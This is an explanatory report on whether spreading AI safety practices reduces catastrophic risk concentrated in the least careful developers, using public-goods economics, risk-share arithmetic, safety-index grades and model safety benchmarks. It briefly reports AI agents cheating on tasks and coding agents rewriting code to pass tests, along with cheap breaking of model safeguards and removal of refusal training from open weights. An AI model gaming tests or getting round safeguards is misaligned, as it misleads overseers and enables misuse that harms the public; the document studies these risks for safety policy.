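# Whether raising average AI safety practice lowers catastrophic risk concentrated in the least careful developers

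## What it means to raise average practice when a few developers carry most of the risk

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in how much they do to keep their systems from causing serious harm. Methods that one careful company develops often spread to others through published papers, shared standards or the law, which improves average practice across the industry. But better average practice may not make a catastrophe less likely, since one developer may be enough to cause it.

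Suppose that ten developers can each build a system able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Over a year, nine of them adopt better tests and stronger safeguards, and the tenth changes nothing. Average practice has improved, but somebody who wants the weapon can still use the tenth developer's system. Halving the risk from the other nine removes only 5% of the total risk if the tenth developer contributes 90% of it, but 45% if all ten contribute equally. The reduction in total risk therefore depends on the tenth developer's share and on whether the example of the other nine eventually changes what it does.

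### Who builds advanced AI

A handful of companies train the most capable systems. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind overtaking one another during 2025, and the same three still lead. More developers had also come close to the frontier, although Gleave, who runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, had half expected rising costs and growing secrecy to leave fewer. SpaceXAI and Meta are among these developers. Both released new models in July 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

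Other developers reach the same level some months later, and many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, whereas users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) showed that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places in one index of general ability and open-weight models held the next four.

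Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

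Open-weight models lag a little further behind the frontier on cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 at the upper end of the newer range, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. All these estimates compare public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

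An ability that worries a frontier company will probably be available from another developer within a year. AISI notes that a developer that releases open weights cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and that people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

### What safety practice consists of, and how it spreads

Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen or to break into a computer network unaided. It also has red teams play the attacker and look for ways around the model's defences. If the tests reveal dangers, the developer guards against misuse by training the model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who its customers are.

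Alignment training deals with a different failure, in which the system itself pursues something nobody intended. Gleave's examples from 2025 include coding agents that rewrote code to pass its tests without doing the job. Security measures protect the weights from theft, which can turn a closed model into an open one overnight. Incident reporting means recording and sharing cases of harm so that other developers can avoid repeating them. Such reporting remains patchy. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 a US government body, the Super Intelligence Force, had only just assigned an official to set up reporting mechanisms.

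Many of the larger developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Their contents vary a good deal. If a model reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, its framework called for halting further development until safeguards caught up. At its highest level, NVIDIA's framework called for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee.

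A developer may not keep the promises in its framework. From here on, "carefulness" means how much a developer actually does to prevent serious harm, which is hard for outsiders to observe. Bengio and colleagues found few external checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard audit for this.

Diffusion is the spread of safety techniques, standards and norms from the developers that first used them to others. It runs through several channels.

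Published research is the easiest way to raise average practice, since anyone can read a paper and copy the method. Gleave's prime example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. No law requires it, but practically every developer uses it because it makes the product better.

Open-source tools do more than papers, because a small company that cannot afford to write its own test suite or monitoring software can download one.

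Shared standards describe adequate practice, and developers often publicly pledge to follow them. Sixteen developers promised safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December, and more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the end of 2025.

Staff who change employers take unwritten habits and know-how with them. Customers such as banks and ministries can also make safety testing a condition of the contract.

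Laws can make voluntary practices mandatory. The EU's AI Act does this for the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and incidents. Governments also act without a statute. OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model.

These channels do not reach the same developers. Research is open to all developers, but they are free to ignore it. Customers have little influence over a developer that gives its weights away, and a Californian statute may have little effect in Beijing. Even so, safety practices do spread to developers that some channels barely reach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls,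 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This was a change for the company, whose GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive-cyber or risky biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It is unclear how much two weeks can achieve, because users can easily strip safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

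### Three things called "the tail"

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a vast scale, such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of power or water systems across a country, or an AI system that permanently escapes human control. People who discuss it often refer to "the tail", meaning the thin end of a distribution, but they use the phrase for three different things.

The careless tail is the few developers with the lowest carefulness. The developers with the largest risk shares are a second group, which may or may not overlap with the first. In statistics, tail outcomes are the rare events at the extreme end of the range of possible harm, whoever causes them.

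The most careless developers do not necessarily have the largest risk shares. Imagine a careful company that has the strongest model in the world and safeguards that stop 999 of every thousand dangerous requests. The person whose request gets through receives expert help with a weapon. A careless company stops no requests at all, but its model can only repeat what a search engine would turn up in a minute. The careless company is far down in the careless tail, yet it contributes almost no catastrophic risk. The careful company contributes some, and it may add more if it uses its strongest models internally, where filters built for customers do not apply.

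The real industry has a mild version of this. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in a semiannual safety ranking in July 2026, and in December its Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison of public models. Risk shares therefore can't be inferred from a ranking of carefulness, because risk also depends on capability and on deployment, meaning who can use the model and under what controls. These results don't prove that Anthropic has the largest risk share.

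GLM-5.2 shows that the two groups can also overlap. It was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, it refused no risky tasks, and its weights were public. A developer plausibly belongs to both groups when it takes little care and releases a highly capable model that it cannot recall.

Incident statistics may be a poor measure of catastrophic risk because most recorded AI incidents are small or moderate harms. Better average practice might well reduce the number of these incidents while leaving the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. A single good safeguard against biological misuse, on the other hand, might remove a large part of the catastrophic risk without changing the incident statistics.

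### Two opposed answers

On one view, raising average practice does little to reduce these risks. Someone who wants to misuse a model and is refused by one will try another, so everyone's protection against misuse depends on the least protected model that is capable enough to do harm. Gleave draws this conclusion about many risks, especially misuse. Economists call these weakest-link risks, because the least careful participant sets the level of danger whatever the others do. Spreading safety techniques seems poorly suited to reducing them, because the developers that adopt a published technique are mostly those that were already looking for one, and they needed it least. A company that ignores a safety method today because it costs money and delays a launch will have the same reasons to ignore it next year, even if its rivals use it by then. Open weights make the problem worse, because later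 safety improvements don't reach the copies already in circulation.

The other answer is that carelessness is rarely a fixed trait. Developers cut corners because they lack know-how or face no penalty for it, and both can change as good practice becomes ordinary. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, much of the harm comes from the gap between best and usual practice, which diffusion narrows. The agenda adds that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Some catastrophic risk also does not depend on the weakest link. Accidents can happen without an attacker seeking out the least careful developer, and a mid-tier developer, one behind the frontier that is neither a safety leader nor hostile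 to safety, makes its own accidents less likely when it improves. Holdouts may be affected too. Courts may come to expect what most developers do, norms may spread faster as more developers adopt them, and a shrinking group of outsiders may be easier to monitor and pressure. This answer relies heavily on such spillovers, which are changes in the behaviour of developers that adopted nothing, caused by others' adoption.

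FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of breaking the safeguards of four frontier models varied more than a hundredfold, and that defences already existed for every weakness the researchers found. Pessimists can cite this as evidence that available defences go unused, while optimists can cite it as evidence that developers could close the gap without any new science.

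Better evidence on each developer's share of the risk would do the most to settle whether the pessimists or the optimists are right. It would have to combine what each developer's models can do, how well their safeguards hold and who can access the models, and cover the open-weight followers as thoroughly as the famous companies. Records that trace serious incidents back to the developer would also help. They would support the pessimists if most incidents came from a few firms that had rejected every safety practice, and the optimists if many came from ordinary lapses at middling firms. It would also help to know what attackers do after a model refuses them. If many give up, or attract enough attention to be caught, good safeguards at nine developers reduce risk more than the weakest-link view implies.

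Spillovers are harder to identify, because a holdout can improve for reasons unrelated to its peers. When Z.ai delayed a release by two weeks, it may have been following the example of American companies that delay risky releases. If so, the practice spread to a developer that had shown little sign of wanting to adopt it. But Z.ai said the reason was its own model's hacking ability, which might alarm a company even without an example to follow.

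## How the risks of separate developers add up

Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Whether nine careful developers can make up for one careless developer depends on how their efforts combine. Economists worked out the main ways this can happen in the case of dikes and city walls, decades before anyone applied them to AI.

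### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it pours over the lowest dike and floods everyone. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells the story with two landowners, one more nervous than the other. If the calmer landowner builds a low dike, the nervous one has no reason to build higher, because the extra height would add no protection.

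Anarchia is a weakest-link case, in which the smallest effort determines how well everyone is protected. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes two alternatives. Under total effort, protection depends on the sum of all efforts, as when many builders strengthen a single wall around a city. Under best shot, it depends only on the greatest effort, as when a city has several walls and the highest one determines whether the city falls.

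Incentives to shirk also differ between the cases. In Varian's two-person model of total effort, whoever gains most from protection relative to its cost does all the work. Under weakest link, a landowner who builds a low dike gets flooded too, so neither gains by shirking. Each matches the other's effort up to the level they would have chosen for themselves. Many outcomes are therefore stable, from no dikes to the height the less willing landowner prefers.

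Hirshleifer expected the islanders to settle on high dikes, but experimental results are mixed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people choose one after another and found the least free riding under weakest link. But according to *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on later experiments, people usually end up with low dikes because they expect somebody else to build low. The order of moves may explain the difference. In Varian's model, people who choose in turn reach the best of the stable outcomes because the first knows that the second will match. AI developers are between choosing in turn and choosing blind, since they can read one another's safety frameworks but see little of what their rivals do.

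In a weakest-link system, even the best stable level of safety is no higher than the least willing participant would choose, and it doesn't rise if everyone else comes to value safety more. Varian shows that when participants' costs differ, a larger group makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer may be less willing than anyone already in the group. If newcomers are identical to the existing members, a weakest-link system stays as reliable as before. The danger from a growing number of AI developers therefore comes largely from the differences between them.

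Real systems often mix these cases. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) describes mixtures of weakest link and total effort by ranking efforts from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce total effort, and putting all the weight on the smallest effort produces weakest link. In a mixture, the weights decline from the smallest effort to the largest, and the faster they decline, the less raising the average helps.

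### Which case fits which catastrophe

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply all three cases to AI. They treat unsafe development as a weakest-link problem because, like a new disease, it can start in one place and endanger everyone. Shared standards for assessing safety need broad participation, so they come under total effort. Best shot covers research breakthroughs that everyone can use once someone has made them, such as better ways to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended.

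Misuse is close to a weakest-link risk, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. In *Secure or Insure*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) studied a variant they called the weakest-target game, in which an attacker breaks into the least protected computer and leaves the rest alone. Owners in this game usually spend more on protection than would be best for the group, because each wants to be slightly better protected than the weakest target. AI developers lack much of this incentive, since misuse of their models mostly harms other people.

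A single model release could be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that publishing the weights of a model with expert-level knowledge of virology could enable unskilled people to engineer catastrophic biological weapons. Releasing a second model of similar ability would add much less danger. For this reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree on judging a release by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers the risk compared with what is already available.

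A model's own risk can differ greatly from its marginal risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how needed for dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If OpenAI had withheld its model, an attacker could have used one of those instead.

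Every developer with a capable enough AI system has its own chance of losing control of it, and one escape may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Greater care at any of these developers therefore lowers the overall risk.

Other harm builds up from many small failures, such as flawed code that AI agents add to the software of banks and hospitals. Each developer adds to this harm roughly in proportion to how much people use its models. This is the total-effort case, where average practice matters most. In the total-effort game of Grossklags and colleagues, the level of protection is the average of everyone's effort.

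The best-shot case applies when one developer can supply a defence for everyone. For example, a careful company's model might find security flaws in a widely used program, so that the program's maintainers can fix them before anyone attacks. This would reduce the damage that other developers' models can do.

### When every developer means well

A harmful release can happen even if no developer is careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates its value separately and imperfectly. A harmful step will still happen if one member overestimates its value badly enough, even if the group's average estimate is sound. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's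 curse.

If each of N members independently has a probability p of mistaking the harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, the step has a true value of −1 and the members' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so each member has about a 16% chance of judging the step to be good. The chance that at least one member acts is then about 50% with four members and 58% with five.

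One of their historical cases resembles a decision to publish a model's weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and none disclosed it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that members share their reasoning, hold a vote, or demand a more favourable estimate before acting alone. They concede that such restraint would also have stopped some valuable acts of defiance, perhaps including the leak of the Pentagon Papers. Restraint also has to be nearly universal to work. In another of their examples, four of five nations agree to obey a majority vote on cooling the planet, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result.

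Better tests could help without universal agreement. In the five-member example, halving the typical size of every member's errors would reduce the chance of the harmful step from 58% to 11%. If only four members improved, the chance would still fall to 23%. Spreading better tests works well here because all five members started out equally likely to make the mistake. If the fifth were certain to act, improving the other four would not reduce the chance of the harmful step.

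### Adding up independent risks

Developers differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, so a formula for their total risk needs a separate probability for each. Let p₁ be the chance that the first developer causes a catastrophe in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to pₙ. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The year passes safely only if every developer avoids a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

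P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The following table applies this to five invented developers. Nobody knows the real figures.

| Developer | Yearly risk | Risk share | Yearly risk if the first four halve theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| C | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.5% | 8.5% | 0.25% |
| E | 5% | 84.7% | 5% |
| All five | 5.85% | 100% | 5.43% |

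The total risk of 5.85% is higher than E's own 5% because the other four developers add to it, so this is not a pure weakest-link case. The total is also well above the average risk of the five, which is 1.18%. If A, B, C and D halve their risks and E changes nothing, the average cut across the five developers is 40%, but the total falls by only about 7%. E could achieve the same reduction alone by cutting its risk from 5% to 4.57%, which is less than a tenth.

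The difference grows over time. If these risks stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 45%. Halving the risk at the first four developers would lower it to 43%, and eliminating the risk from E would lower it to 9%.

A simpler rule gives nearly the same answers. For two developers, the formula multiplies out to p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. If each has a risk of 1%, the last term is only 0.01%, so the total is almost exactly the sum of the two risks. The same holds for any number of developers as long as their combined risk is small. A developer's risk share, written s, is then its own risk divided by this sum. If the first developer cuts its risk by a fraction r₁, the sum falls by r₁p₁, which is a fraction s₁r₁ of the total. Adding up the cuts of all the developers gives the risk-share rule:

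Proportional fall in total risk ≈ s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

In the example, developers A to D together have a risk share of 15.3% and halve their risks, so the rule gives a fall of 7.6%. The exact figure is 7.3%.

Engineers use the same addition for a series system, which fails when any one of its components does. The US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives the failure rate of such a system as the sum of its components' rates. The sum is exact for rates (expected failures per unit of time), even when the risks are large.

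The rule differs from an average of carefulness, which counts every developer equally, because it weights each improvement by the developer's risk share.

### When the risks are not independent

The rule assumes that each developer's risk stays the same when the others change theirs. The assumption can fail if developers respond to one another, as they do in race models such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where one disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms. It can also fail if the risks have a common cause.

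The dikes in Anarchia share a common cause of failure, because the same flood reaches all of them. Any flood that crosses the higher dikes also crosses the lowest one. If the five developers' risks were perfectly correlated in this way, the formula would reduce to the weakest-link case. The total would be exactly E's 5%, and halving the other four risks would not reduce it.

Correlation makes little difference to the total in this example because E dominates it. It matters much more when developers have similar levels of risk. Five developers with a risk of 1.18% each would have a total risk of 5.76% if they failed independently, but only 1.18% if they always failed together. In the second case, improvement at some of them would reduce total risk by much less than the rule predicts. If all the risk came from one hidden flaw in a training method that all five used, and four of them fixed it,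 the rule would predict an 80% fall in total risk, but the flaw would cause a catastrophe at the fifth developer as often as before. Misuse can work in the same way if an attacker whom four models refuse turns to a fifth.

AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern for forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind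 had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Similar training data and methods may be the reason.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how strong such agreement looks depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. Wrong exam answers are also very different from catastrophes. These findings make full independence doubtful, but they don't show how strongly catastrophic risks are correlated.

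Another gap in the rule is that it counts only a developer's reduction of its own risk. A careful developer may also protect people from other developers' systems, which would support the optimists' view. If one company supplied a defence that stopped a tenth of all catastrophes, regardless of which developer would have caused them, the total in the five-developer example would fall from 5.85% to 5.27%, a larger reduction than A, B, C and D achieve together by halving their own risks.

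Potential victims can partly protect themselves. Brooks objects to the story of Anarchia that a landowner could build a dike around their whole property and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. With two owners on a square island, this takes only 50% more dike than protecting the coast alone. A hospital or a government can likewise strengthen its networks against attackers who use somebody else's model, but keeping out a pandemic is much harder. Low-cost defences may also deter attacks. In Varian's model of a contest between a defender and an attacker, the attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to potential loss is lower than the attacker's ratio of cost to potential gain.

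A defence that relies on AI may be weaker than it looks if different models make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that such correlations matter especially for defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A careful company's model might therefore miss some of the same dangers as a careless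 company's model.

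## The argument that only developers already willing to be careful adopt safety practices

In the five-developer example, halving the risk at four developers barely lowered the total, because the fifth carried most of the risk and changed nothing. Pessimists about diffusion think the real industry works this way. Their argument has three premises:

1. Adoption is mostly voluntary, and the developers that adopt safety practices are those that were already careful.
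2. Most catastrophic risk comes from the developers that don't adopt them.
3. Adoption has no spillover, so the developers that don't adopt carry on as before.

If all three hold, diffusion barely lowers total risk.

The risk-share rule shows how much each premise contributes. Let q be the combined risk share of the non-adopters, r the fraction by which adopters cut their own risk, and k the fraction by which the non-adopters' risk falls because others adopted. Then:

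Proportional fall in total risk ≈ (1 − q)r + qk

Careful developers have already removed much of the risk they know how to remove, so r is probably small. Suppose that non-adopters hold 90% of the risk, adopters cut theirs by 20%, and there is no spillover. Total risk then falls by 2%. If spillovers also lowered the non-adopters' risk by 10%, total risk would fall by 11%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the absence of spillovers, which in turn depends on courts, norms and outside pressure. The other two premises are about the developers themselves, and some evidence on those premises already exists.

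### Who holds which part

Gleave accepts much of the claim that the risk is concentrated in the least careful developers. He said that for many risks, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". The published summary of his talk leaves out the qualification about many risks, so his remark seems to apply to every risk.

He still asks researchers to turn their methods into standard practices, and to develop techniques that improve the product so much that developers would use them without any law. He also wants every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability to be safe, even if it is far behind the frontier. That level could rise as society becomes better defended, but not merely because somebody has released a stronger model. His organisation has since drawn up a minimum standard for safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as made up entirely of defences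 that other developers already use.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that, without common rules, a few motivated companies strengthen their controls while others neglect basic safeguards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that self-regulation was failing and that only binding standards would work. The argument against relying on safety practices to spread voluntarily can thus support legislation, which would reach developers that don't want to adopt such practices.

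### Seven companies' grades, a year apart

The institute's index is the ranking that Anthropic led in July 2026. The institute's staff collect public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a survey. Independent experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance, and information sharing. The grades are converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

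Seven companies appear in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The 2025 edition lists Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
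| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.47 | +0.07 |

Improvement in safety practices evidently isn't confined to the leading companies. Meta and Z.ai, which both started below the average, gained the most, and Anthropic's score hardly changed. If only careful companies adopted safety practices, the highest-scoring companies should have made most of the gains.

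But xAI's fall offset more than half of the other six companies' combined gains. The three leaders rose by an average of 0.15, while the average for the other four went from 0.82 in 2025 to 0.83 in 2026. Without xAI, the lower group would have gained slightly more than the leaders, so the apparent widening of the gap between the groups depends on xAI alone. Judging by the grades, xAI became less careful while the mean for all seven companies rose.

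The domain grades support the pessimists' argument more. Risk assessment includes testing for dangerous capabilities, so it is more relevant to catastrophic risk than most of the other domains. Z.ai and DeepSeek received an F there in both years, while OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C+. In 2025 only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported substantial testing for capabilities that could help with large-scale biological or cyber attacks. Regulation may also explain part of Z.ai's gain, since the Future of Life Institute attributes the company's 2026 rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to any safety leadership.

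These scores are not fully comparable across years, because both the indicators and the reviewers changed. The number of indicators grew from 33 to 37. The two newest, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to the current harms domain, where xAI dropped from D+ to F. They can't explain its whole decline, because its grades also fell from C− to F in governance and from C+ to D in information sharing. Only four people served on both the six-member panel of 2025 and the seven-member panel of 2026, and reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit.

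A third edition came out between the two summers. Cumming (2025) announced it in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and reported that the top performers were widening their lead. DeepSeek rose from an F to a D in that edition but was back to an F by the following summer. Its gain of 0.10 over the year is too small to mean much.

The average also depends on which companies are included. The 2026 edition also covered Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.87, and Mistral, the leading European developer, which came last with 0.33. Including them lowers the 2026 mean from 1.47 to 1.27. The industry average can therefore fall even if every established company improves, provided the newcomers are careless enough.

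The most serious problem is that the grades largely reward disclosure. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing can look the same as one that doesn't test. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell these cases apart, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights.

The survey makes this problem worse for the two companies whose changes stand out. Meta answered it in 2026 but not in 2025, and xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence on the others, so some of Meta's rise and xAI's fall may reflect what the companies chose to reveal. Besides the missing survey response, the reviewers complained that they found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results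 to release decisions, though this doesn't establish that no such team exists.

A high grade also does not guarantee that a company will keep its promises. The leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause development, and the highest score, Anthropic's 2.66, is only a C+.

### How the models themselves behave

Testing a model directly reduces reliance on what its developer discloses. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models. Its attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google DeepMind ranked third in the index that month and xAI seventh of nine, so a developer can earn a respectable grade for policy even if its safeguards are cheap to break.

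Several broader measurements followed in December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. The score counts both behaviors because a model that refused everything would be useless, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

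The testers tried to reproduce the conditions a motivated attacker would face. They reached closed models through the developers' own services, but ran open-weight models on their own machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers, as an attacker could. The index is therefore a good measure of how easily people can misuse a model but a poorer measure of how careful its developer is, because an open-weight developer gets no credit for building an excellent classifier that users can leave out.

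Safety differs widely even among closed models from leading companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that an attack seeking help with a weapon breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. Gray Swan also gives AI agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google DeepMind released in the same month as Neon, cheated in 18.6%, so a single figure for a developer's carefulness can hide a good deal of variation between its products.

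Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst as a group. This fits the pessimists' picture of a careless group of developers whose models anyone can download.

The group varies widely, however. On 3 December the evaluation company Arena published its first safety ranking of AI agents, which covered 15 models, all open-weight. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, out of 180,000 real conversations. Each model attempted every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small,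 from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 8.4%. It was also the most capable open-weight model in Raschka's comparison that day, so the open-weight model that could do the most damage was among those less likely to help. However, its users can still train it to refuse less.

Retrying a request raises attackers' success rate, but less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again. Given five attempts at the same request, attackers would have succeeded 28.8% of the time on average, compared with 56% if each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success.

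Each of these tests covers a single point in time, so they show that carefulness varies widely, but not whether careless developers take up safety practices when others do. An industry with a longer record can help answer that question.

### What happened when the chemical industry adopted a code

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on environmental protection, health and safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control.

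Lenox names three problems with voluntary programmes. In adverse selection, the worst performers join because they have the most to gain from a better reputation. In moral hazard, firms join and then do little. In free riding, firms stay out but still benefit when the industry's image improves. All three arise because the public tends to blame the whole industry for one firm's disaster.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox found that the chemical firms that joined a self-regulation program tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. This is adverse selection, the opposite of what pessimists about AI expect, which is that careful developers will adopt safety practices and careless ones will stay away. The participating firms also improved more slowly after joining than the firms outside the program. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation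 is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform.

Careless firms did adopt Responsible Care, which contradicts the first premise as worded. But adopting the code did not make them careful, so the case still supports the premise's underlying point. Something similar has happened in AI. Z.ai promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from the company.

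Comparing members with non-members can easily mislead, because firms choose whether to join. This is the problem of self-selection:

Observed difference = effect of joining + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose that five well-run plants have one accident a year between them and five badly run plants have four. If the well-run plants join a safety programme that does nothing, members will have a quarter as many accidents as non-members, and the programme will look effective. If the badly run plants join instead, and the programme prevents one of their four accidents, members will still have three times as many accidents as non-members, and the programme will look harmful.

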